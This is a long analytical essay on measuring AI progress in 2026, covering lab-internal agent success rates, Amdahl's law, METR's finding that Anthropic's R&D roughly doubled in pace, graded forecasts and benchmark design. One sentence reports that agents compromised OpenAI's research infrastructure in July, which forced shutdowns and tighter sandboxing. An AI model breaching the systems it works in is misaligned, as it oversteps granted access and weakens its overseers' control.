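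Naam's window of June to October is short. At the benchmark pace, an 80% horizon would slightly more than double in four months, for example from five and a half minutes to 12. If difficulty varies as little between two and 30 minutes on OpenAI's tasks as Fithian found on METR's, a small error in the success rate could change a horizon in that range by a factor of two or more. Progress since June may also have differed from the trend since March. If progress had been steady, those four months would account for 0.6 of the total gain of 1.05 in log-odds, but most of the gain could have come in the spring.

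Those months were also unusual for OpenAI. On 20 July, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments and paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. From 7 August, OpenAI required researchers to run its Astra model in more secure environments. These measures could have slowed its agents' improvement or limited what they could do for researchers. Benchmark scores would not reflect the effect of restrictions inside the company.

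### Are researchers delegating harder work?

The success rate of agents in a company's records depends on which tasks employees delegate to them. As agents improve, researchers may trust them with harder tasks, and failures on those tasks hide some of the improvement. OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level work. Grouping tasks by length removes part of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in how clearly a researcher can specify them.

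As an illustration, the following figures reproduce the rise from 23% to 46%.

| | Share of tasks, March | Success, March | Share of tasks, October | Success, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 25% | 50% | 65% |
| Open-ended | 10% | 5% | 50% | 27% |
| All tasks | 100% | 23% | 100% | 46% |

If researchers had kept delegating the same mix of tasks as in March, the success rate in October would have been 61%. The published figures would then understate progress, and the gap between benchmark scores and reliability on real work could be closing.

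The mix of tasks can also shift the other way, toward work that agents do well, as researchers learn what agents are good at. Between January and August, agents' output for monitoring training runs and for technical help grew notably. Agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks, compared with 25% of inference code tasks. If a company delegated only monitoring and inference code, and monitoring rose from 10% to 40% of the tasks, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% even if the agents had not improved.

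Both changes probably happened at OpenAI, and the published totals don't show which had the larger effect. Benchmarks avoid this problem by giving every model the same tasks. The rise at OpenAI is good evidence that agents have become more useful to its researchers, but weaker evidence about how fast the agents' abilities are growing.

### Why a laboratory speeds up less than its agents

OpenAI's researchers use agents much more than they did a year ago. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. By November, according to Udinmwen, the heaviest users were using $23,000 a day. For every day of human work, the research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would have quadrupled its research labour.

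OpenAI does not expect research to speed up by anything like that much, because AI research has many steps and a failure at any of them can hold up the rest. The standard formula for this situation comes from computer engineering, where it is known as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

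For example, if a project takes 100 days and AI makes 60 days of the work ten times faster, those 60 days become six. The other 40 stay the same, so the project takes 46 days, which is about 2.2 times faster overall.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI twice as fast | AI ten times as fast | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

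Once AI does 60% of the work ten times faster, further gains in speed hardly matter. In a project that would take 100 days without AI, making the AI infinitely fast would save only six more days, while extending it to another 20% of the work at the same tenfold speed would save 18. An agent that fails at three-quarters of the tasks involving inference code can therefore limit a laboratory's progress, even if it monitors training runs almost perfectly.

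The steps that AI can't speed up also take a larger share of people's time, growing from 40% of the project to 87% in the example. A researcher on the project would spend most of the day on the tasks AI does worst, and might reasonably feel that AI isn't much help, even though the project takes less than half as long as before.

Anthropic's figures show that one activity can speed up much more than the work as a whole. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even if the code were just as good and writing it had taken half the time on each project, the formula would give an overall speed-up of only 1.8 times. Anthropic also tests each new model on making some training code run faster. The speed-up rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025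 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but faster code saves time only where running that code was the slow step.

The formula is too rigid in some respects, because it assumes that the steps happen one after another and that people keep doing the same project in the same way. When coding takes less work, researchers can run more experiments and choose among better results. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though the company's computing power had also grown.

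AI can also remove a bottleneck. Teams at OpenAI have held office hours to help researchers whose experiments failed for technical reasons. Agents now solve many of these problems, so attendance has fallen, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. But people still do most of the planning. They set priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a very small share of what OpenAI's agents write.

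Computing power may be the hardest limit to remove. If half of a project's time goes to waiting for training runs, improvements in coding and planning can at most double its speed, unless researchers find a way to use fewer or smaller runs.

### Google and Anthropic compared

Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research. Decrypt reports that Google's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, but Google credited its score to more computing power and organisational investment. AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much. If coding takes a quarter of the time and AI makes it five times faster, the whole process speeds up by only 25%, which would be hard to detect in an index of model scores.

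Google's leaders have since put more weight on AI's contribution. In an interview reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in Google DeepMind's recent gains. The October report concerned an earlier period, and AI could be a major factor in progress without having made it much faster. Still, his comment makes it harder to assume that the report reflects Google's current view.

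METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic, as described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). From August to October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked at the company, held some 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

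The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

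Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best index scores nearly doubled in April 2024, a month after METR's baseline begins. So Anthropic's recent pace is about twice a rate that was already fast by historical standards.

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions include METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the part that would matter most for comparing Anthropic with Google.

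Anthropic's own estimates were similar. In August it said in the public version of its risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this risk.

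A doubling on the index could also include a one-off jump. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump at the release of Mythos with no other change in pace. The newer internal models make that reading difficult. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace fits quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because the jump would not recur every year. The same user reads the chart as showing that the index is now rising by 29 points a year. If there was a jump and a smaller change in pace, future growth would be nearer 25 points a year, still much faster than the old rate of about 15.

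Even a lasting acceleration need not come from AI. METR attributes perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, but is very uncertain about this and thinks other factors contributed to the initial increase in late 2025. On a simple reading, progress would now be 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help and twice as fast with it. The causes are also hard to separate at OpenAI, where pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, suddenly improved. Responding to a METR analysis of this improvement, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled with pretraining for two years, so the improvement could have come from fixing old problems and applying two years of ordinary human research all at once.

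Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI really has doubled Anthropic's pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods, and AI is speeding up only the methods. If better methods account for half to two-thirds of normal progress, they must arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.

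Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and AI does not supply more computing power for the experiments. If labour and computing matter equally, making discoveries three times as fast requires nine times the labour. Cotra considers a speed-up of two to three times, which would require four to nine times the labour. She raises her estimate to about ten times because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

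This calculation is more optimistic than Amdahl's law because it assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce computing power, though with diminishing returns. Under Amdahl's law, if experiments take more than a third of the time and AI can't shorten them, no amount of labour can triple the pace of discovery. One of the main uncertainties about how far this acceleration can go is therefore whether researchers can substitute thought for experiments.

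The findings on Google and Anthropic may be closer than they appear. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers could fit a modest speed-up at Google that the company did not consider significant. Anthropic may also have stronger agents, or research that depends more on coding. METR's estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on those tasks but at about the same rate as before on messier work. The acceleration would then widen the gap between benchmarks and real work.

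## How have earlier claims of a stall or of steady advance fared?

People on both sides of this argument have made predictions that are now old enough to check. The most useful are dated, based on a stated view about uneven or steady progress, and specific enough to turn out wrong. On the stall side, a March 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong meets these conditions, and François Chollet's argument from his own puzzle tests meets them more loosely. On the other side are Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast and the AI 2027 scenario. All four are prominent and carefully thought out, so their record doesn't show how well forecasters do in general.

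### The bear case

Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, predicted that no known way of improving AI would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any kind of thinking. He expected larger models to bring small conveniences and "meaningless benchmark jumps". He thought reinforcement learning would make models reliable on fixed sets of tasks, but that they would fail on other tasks and coding agents would keep breaking down on complex projects. He expected language models to still be only useful tools in the 2030s.

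He reasoned that models are good at particular tasks and close variations of them, roughly those whose solutions appear in their training data. A person who can do one task in a field can usually do similar ones, but a model might do the first perfectly and fail at the rest. A benchmark full of familiar tasks would then show rapid progress even if models became hardly more useful for new work.

Ruthenis expected rival views to lose most of their plausibility by the end of 2025. In a separate discussion, he called the real performance of OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and GPT-6 a decisive test. He doubted that AI would "solve" mathematics, but said that if it did, the rest of his predictions might fail too. One reader complained that the other results he said would change his mind were so close to AGI that they would give no early warning.

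AI has advanced much further in mathematics than Ruthenis expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the best score on FrontierMath rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, and that AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October. Ruthenis had guessed that AI would beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, which was too early, but he underestimated how well it would do at research. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that Levent Alpöge has since proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Because the solutions to these problems were not in any training data, the results count against Ruthenis's explanation as well as his forecast.

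Coding agents have also done things he thought they could not do. According to Cotra, by early March 2026 they had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into computer instructions) and had adapted a large game to run on a new system. These projects would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect and the goals were unusually well specified, but agents that failed on every complex codebase could not have produced them.

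Ruthenis was more accurate about work that is hard to check. The strongest evidence against him comes from programming and mathematics, and none of the models in Epoch's office tests met the standard for an employee. Models have improved at judging arguments and at legal work, but nobody has shown that they are improving as quickly there as in programming and mathematics. Ruthenis had expected AI companies to sell useful tools, so he isn't refuted by their commercial success, which Todd's figures put at $100 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic together by July 2026.

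### How fast a named weakness can close

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests around tasks that people find easy and AI systems find hard, and for years AI scores seemed to have reached a ceiling. According to The Decoder, he argued that models grew enormously up to GPT-4.5 but still scored only about 10% on the original test, while people scored above 95%. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

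In March 2025, the ARC Prize foundation launched ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In the foundation's annual contest, where systems run offline on limited hardware, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

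ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, went even faster. It consists of simple games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve every game, but the leading models scored below 1% at launch.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, with saved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
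| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The difference between the columns comes from the software around the model. In the standard set-up, a model can keep notes, but the software deletes its private reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model therefore had to work out each game afresh on every turn. In long games, the model also lost the oldest part of the record. When OpenAI saved the reasoning and summarised long histories, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

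OpenAI also estimates that the average human tester would score about 48% on those games. People can solve all of them, but the score depends on how few moves a player needs. A model that scores 60% may therefore be playing better than a typical person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the publicity for GPT-6 Astra compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different set-ups. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. The standard set-up is better for comparing models, while a set-up with saved reasoning is closer to what customers use.

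GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's broad index of benchmark results, the same as the model it replaced. It invented facts less often but did worse on simulated banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. So a model can reduce a well-known weakness without improving on average at other things. The index may not reflect all of the gain, since GPT-6 Astra was the only one of five models to solve any of Epoch's open mathematical problems.

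Specialised systems can also do well on ARC without being useful for much else. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, scored 13% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles with a program that has no neural network. Faisal reports 36% in the contest's public rankings for a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3 with an openly available model, and credits many separate engineering choices, such as having agents record each game's confirmed rules in files they could consult later.

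ARC is better evidence against a ceiling than for general progress. Years of low scores were a poor predictor of the next 20 months. Chollet's statement about pretraining may still be right, because developers had meanwhile added reasoning and reinforcement learning. But anyone who took the flat scores as a limit on AI as a whole was wrong. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Its designers look for tasks that current models can't do, so low scores at launch would not indicate a slowdown.

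### Forecasts that extended the trend

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast METR's 50% time horizon for the end of the year. The horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend would have brought it to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She chose a median of 24 hours in case a faster recent pace continued, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours.

In February, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. That was half her median forecast, but ten months remained, and in March she wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. Her new guess was more than 100 hours.

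That revision may have gone too far. A single noisy result in February was a weak basis for quadrupling her forecast. If the working week reported for recent models means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the November result was at the top of her January range. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would need almost five more months to reach 100 hours. METR's newer tasks differ from the ones she was forecasting, so neither forecast can be scored exactly.

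The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, made many more predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast events had moved relative to their scenario. A pace of 50% would mean that a change the scenario expected to take ten months took 20. In February 2026 they estimated the overall pace of the measurable predictions at about 65%, and in July they raised the estimate to roughly 75% after a preliminary look at newer data. Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on schedule, including one that agents would be impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice.

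| AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this by October |
| 80% time horizon, on the path the forecasters intended | 104% of the predicted pace |
| 80% time horizon, on the path they published by mistake | 66% of the predicted pace |

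The scenario was most clearly wrong about the coding score, which it predicted would rise 13 points from 72% but which rose only 2.5. Revenue, which depends on whether customers find the systems useful, grew slightly faster than predicted. Ruthenis would have expected the reverse, though by then the benchmark was a poor measure of progress because scores were close to the maximum and some of its tests were faulty.

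The forecasters have since revised their timelines in both directions. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

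The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

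Their main reason was METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. They used it to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, and that its contribution was therefore five months ahead of the scenario. In August, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The forecasters' methods now give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

This conclusion depends heavily on one company and on well-specified tasks. METR also judged that faster growth in computing power for training could not explain the acceleration, but the evidence for this is redacted, as 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) points out. If models improve more slowly at choosing research questions, the date could be much too early. Naam's comparison of AI 2027 with OpenAI's internal records gives some reason for that doubt.

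The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours argues that opinion about AI has swung far more than AI progress, which has continued month after month. The AI 2027 forecasters' revisions are an example of these swings, though the forecasters gave reasons for them and published changes in both directions.

Todd's review covers a wider range of forecasters, most of whom expected slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026. He had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, and models beat that a year early. Most members of one forecasting panel expected models to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April.

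Todd attributes his mistakes partly to reading scores in percentage points, which made early gains on hard tests look small. He and most other forecasters did better on the economy, correctly expecting no large effects on employment or total output by now. People who expected steady progress have been right about the tests, or too cautious, but that progress has not changed the wider economy much so far.

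### Driverless cars

Self-driving cars have a much longer record of impressive demonstrations and late delivery. Five driverless vehicles completed a desert course of more than 130 miles in 2005, and a blind man rode alone in one of Google's cars on public streets in 2015. In 2016, Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but it did not. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, did not open a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix until 2020.

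Steady improvement can take this long to become useful. At the 20-month doubling time that METR estimated for Tesla's system, a car that needs help every ten miles would take 11 years to need it only every 1,000 miles. It would improve at the same pace throughout, but it would still need a driver for most of that time. An observer who saw only that there was no driverless service yet could easily mistake this for a stall.

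By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on 11 November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but continued its city service. By the end of the month, it had issued two safety recalls, one without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

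The good safety record and the ban are compatible. An average over millions of ordinary miles shows little about how a car will behave at a police roadblock, and cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake there. AI agents in offices have the same problem, but a company can often undo their mistakes or check the work before using it, so they could go from demonstration to dependable service much faster than self-driving cars.

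### Claims still waiting for a test

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) publishes an expert assessment every five years. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) describes the edition of 10 November 2026. The 12-person panel credits the main advances since 2021 to scaling, which means using ever more data and computing power. It thinks that developers are now running short of new, high-quality data and that computing for the leading models costs too much.

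Despite the headline, the panel expects AI to keep improving through better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Stanford HAI, the institute that runs the study, says the report describes a technology that "has outrun both expectations and governance".

Some evidence already suggests that progress can continue without much larger training runs. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess, though they were very unsure, was that no company had trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. Yet time horizons grew quickly over that year. But Google partly attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score in October to more computing power, which suggests that scaling could still improve results.

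The panel also writes that "AI is not yet paying its way", because its effects do not show up in economic statistics or companies' returns. High revenue at AI companies does not contradict this, since their customers may not yet be earning back what they spend on AI. The panel warns that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it", so it is safer to rely on its judgment about the present than to infer anything from it about 2027.

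Two opposing predictions can be checked sooner. The sceptical *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecasts that AI will get better at mediocre writing without producing good books, and that none of AI 2027's more dramatic events will happen. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to surpass human researchers in 2027. Their central forecast will have failed if no leading company would choose AI over its whole research staff by the end of that year. The prediction about books will be harder to judge, because critics will disagree about which ones are good.

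## Which measurements would tell a stall from a lag?

If AI has not surpassed human researchers by the end of 2027, we won't necessarily know why. The missing skills might have stopped improving, or they might be eighteen months away. To find out, researchers need measurements for which the four accounts of the gap predict different results.

| Observation | Stall | Lag | Measurement | Bottleneck |
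|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in log-odds between benchmarks and real work | Widens | Stays about the same | Shrinks when both use similar tasks and the same pass mark | Steady for the AI's own work, but wider for an organisation's finished output |
| 80% time horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Falls | Stays about the same | Changes when testers fix faulty tasks or timings | No change expected |
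| Results on fresh, unpublished tasks | New models barely beat old ones on hard tasks | New models gain as much as on public tests, from a lower start | Scores fall on fresh versions of public tests, closing part of the gap | New models gain as much as on public tests |
| Expert and automatic grades for the same output | Expert grades rise more slowly | Both rise at the same pace | The gap depends on the pass mark | Both rise, but finished work does not keep up |
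| Output when people and process stay the same | Newer models add little | Newer models add more each time, after a delay | Output follows scores on well-matched tests | Newer models add little until the process changes |

The stall and lag accounts predict different results in every row, but the stall and bottleneck accounts predict the same result in the last one. If a newer model adds little to a team's output, someone has to change the process to see whether the stall or the bottleneck account is right. The measurement account is the easiest to test, because it predicts that the gap will change when testers change the test but keep the same model.

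The stall account predicts a falling 80% share only if dependability has stalled. A stall in research judgment alone could leave that share unchanged on software tasks. Similarly, a constant delay gives a constant gap in log-odds only if success falls equally steeply with task length in both kinds of work. Three doublings of the horizon add about 1.7 log-odds on a curve with GPT-5's slope of 0.56, but only 0.84 on a curve half as steep. A pure lag could then produce a widening gap in log-odds, so researchers should also report the gap in doublings wherever they can measure it.

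### Why a ranking is not enough

Most benchmarks were not designed to measure rates of progress. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that their main scientific product is a ranking of models. His best example is ImageNet, the image-classification test that dominated the 2010s. Researchers later trained the main model designs of that period from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matched ImageNet only in size, and the designs ranked in the same order. But accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets.

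Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* suggests asking which property of a benchmark survives: the ordering of models, the level of their scores, or the construct, meaning the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. The ordering is of little help in telling a stall from a lag, because newer models could beat older ones in either case and only the margins would differ.

Hardt thinks even rankings have become less reliable, because a worse model may rank higher if it "crammed better" for the test. His remedy is to train every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) achieves something similar with reinforcement learning and no separate training data. The models' rankings on two sets of mathematics problems differed considerably before this training and were much more alike afterwards.

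The same method could test the measurement account. If a new model leads an old one by two units of log-odds before both are trained equally on practice tasks, and by one unit afterward, familiarity with the test probably accounts for about half of the apparent progress. But outsiders often cannot train the leading closed models, and much real work has no set of practice tasks.

Benchmark results can also affect the progress they are supposed to measure. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), AI systems failed to beat simple statistical methods on a 1987 speech test, which helped bring on an "AI winter". Funding dried up, and the field recovered only after a neural network succeeded on ImageNet in 2012.

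### A fixed panel of real tasks

The most useful single study would be a panel, a set of real tasks that testers give to every new model under the same conditions. METR (2026) acknowledges that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. Tasks chosen this way are likely to show fast progress soon afterwards. A panel should instead be a random sample of work that people have already done, including tasks that are trivial for models and tasks they may not manage for a decade.

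Every output should get two grades, one from a program or AI judge and one from an expert, as in METR's study of software maintainers. Experts may become stricter or more lenient over several years. Testers can check for this by mixing old outputs with new ones, without telling the experts which is which. If the experts accepted 40% of the old outputs in the first year but accept only 30% of the same outputs in the second, their standard has risen by 0.44 in log-odds. A new model that scores 45% in the second year would have scored about 56% under the original standard.

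AI judges can reduce the cost of expert grading, and statistical methods can correct a judge's bias using a small number of human grades. But Hardt reports that when the models under test are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would. In that case, a panel that needs 1,000 expert grades would still need at least 500.

Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* proposes having AI work graded by judges who already grade human work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. Law reviews, scientific conferences and short-story contests could do the same. They have decades of practice at judging work that no program can score, but their standards depend on the quality of the other entries. If human entrants also use better AI every year, a model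 could improve steadily without winning more often.

A panel also has to stay out of training data. Testing a closed model usually means sending the tasks to its developer's servers, so even if the tasks are private, testers need the developer to agree not to keep them. Testers could replace a quarter of the panel each year and run several models on both the old and new tasks to link the results.

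A fair test for contamination would pair each public task with a new one of the same kind and difficulty. Comparing existing public and private tasks is a poor substitute, because the two sets may contain different kinds of work. When METR removed the public tasks from its set, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven, while most models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. Nearly all the difference came from a few tasks in which the model had to optimise something. Opus 4.6 is unusually good at such work, and Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, so the drop may reflect that strength rather than contamination.

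### How many tasks would it take?

Measuring high reliability takes far more tasks than measuring a 50% horizon. If a model succeeds on all n tasks, testers can be 95% confident that its true success rate is above p once pⁿ falls below 5%. The table applies this to six groups of tasks, which together span lengths from half a minute to about 34 hours, with each group covering a fourfold range.

| Success rate to establish | Tasks per group, with no failures | Tasks for all six groups |
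|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 84 |
| 95% | 59 | 354 |
| 99% | 299 | 1,794 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 17,970 |

These are minimums. A model with a true success rate of exactly 99% would complete 299 tasks without a failure only 5% of the time. METR also estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 tasks in each group, and says they must be highly varied. Otherwise the test could miss the kind of task that the model fails in use. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%.

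METR's January 2026 set had 228 tasks. Measuring a 95% horizon would require a set about one and a half times as large, and a 99% horizon would require one almost eight times as large. People should attempt the same tasks for comparison. According to METR, some research on human reliability estimates that people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks, so many people might not have much of a 99% horizon either.

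Running each task more often does not replace testing a wider range of tasks. METR typically gives a model eight attempts at each task, but the results are highly correlated. Fithian found that all the attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. With a correlation of 0.7 between attempts, eight runs on each of 30 tasks would be about as informative about the average success rate as single runs on 41 tasks. Repeated runs are still useful because they show whether a model fails at random or always on the same tasks.

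Tracking the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons from model to model has a further problem, because METR calculates both horizons from the same fitted curve. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the original 2025 study, found 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50% ones.

If we assume that every model's curve has the same slope, which gives the best predictions, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is also the same for every model, and no data could show it falling. If the slope can vary, the ratio becomes very sensitive to a few easy tasks. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. The ratio rose from about a tenth to about a quarter.

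The ratio of fitted horizons is a weak test of the stall account. A better test would be to count successes directly on many short tasks and many long ones, and see whether the two success rates rise together in log-odds.

### How long would the comparison take?

Even with a good panel, a difference in rates takes time to detect. In this example, the horizon doubles three times a year on benchmarks and 1.5 times a year on real work, so the gap grows by 1.5 doublings a year. Each horizon estimate has a standard error of one doubling.

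That error is realistic for recent models. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval covers about 3.5 doublings, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.9 doublings. For earlier models, the standard error was nearer half a doubling.

The simplest study measures both horizons at the start and again at the end. The change in the gap then depends on four estimates, each with a variance of 1, so the change has a variance of 4 and a standard error of two doublings. A change of two standard errors is therefore four doublings, which takes 32 months if the gap grows by 1.5 doublings a year.

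By then the benchmark horizon would have doubled eight times. If it started at 40 hours, it would end above 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. No current test has tasks that long, so the study would reach the limit of what the benchmark can measure before it had an answer.

Using the same tasks at both dates helps, because some of the error comes from the choice of tasks. If the panel happens to be unusually easy, it will raise both the early and late estimates, and most of that error cancels when researchers subtract one from the other. Measuring more models helps too, because researchers can fit a line through all the results. For n models released at even intervals over T years, the standard error of the gap's yearly growth is

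s / (T × √(n(n + 1) / (12(n − 1))))

where s is the standard error of the gap for one model. With separate tasks for each estimate, s is √2. If half of the variance in each horizon estimate comes from the tasks and cancels, s falls to 1. If three-quarters cancels, it falls to about 0.71. The table gives the number of months until the expected difference reaches two standard errors.

| Models measured | New tasks each time | Same tasks, half the variance cancels | Same tasks, three-quarters cancels |
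|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 23 | 16 |
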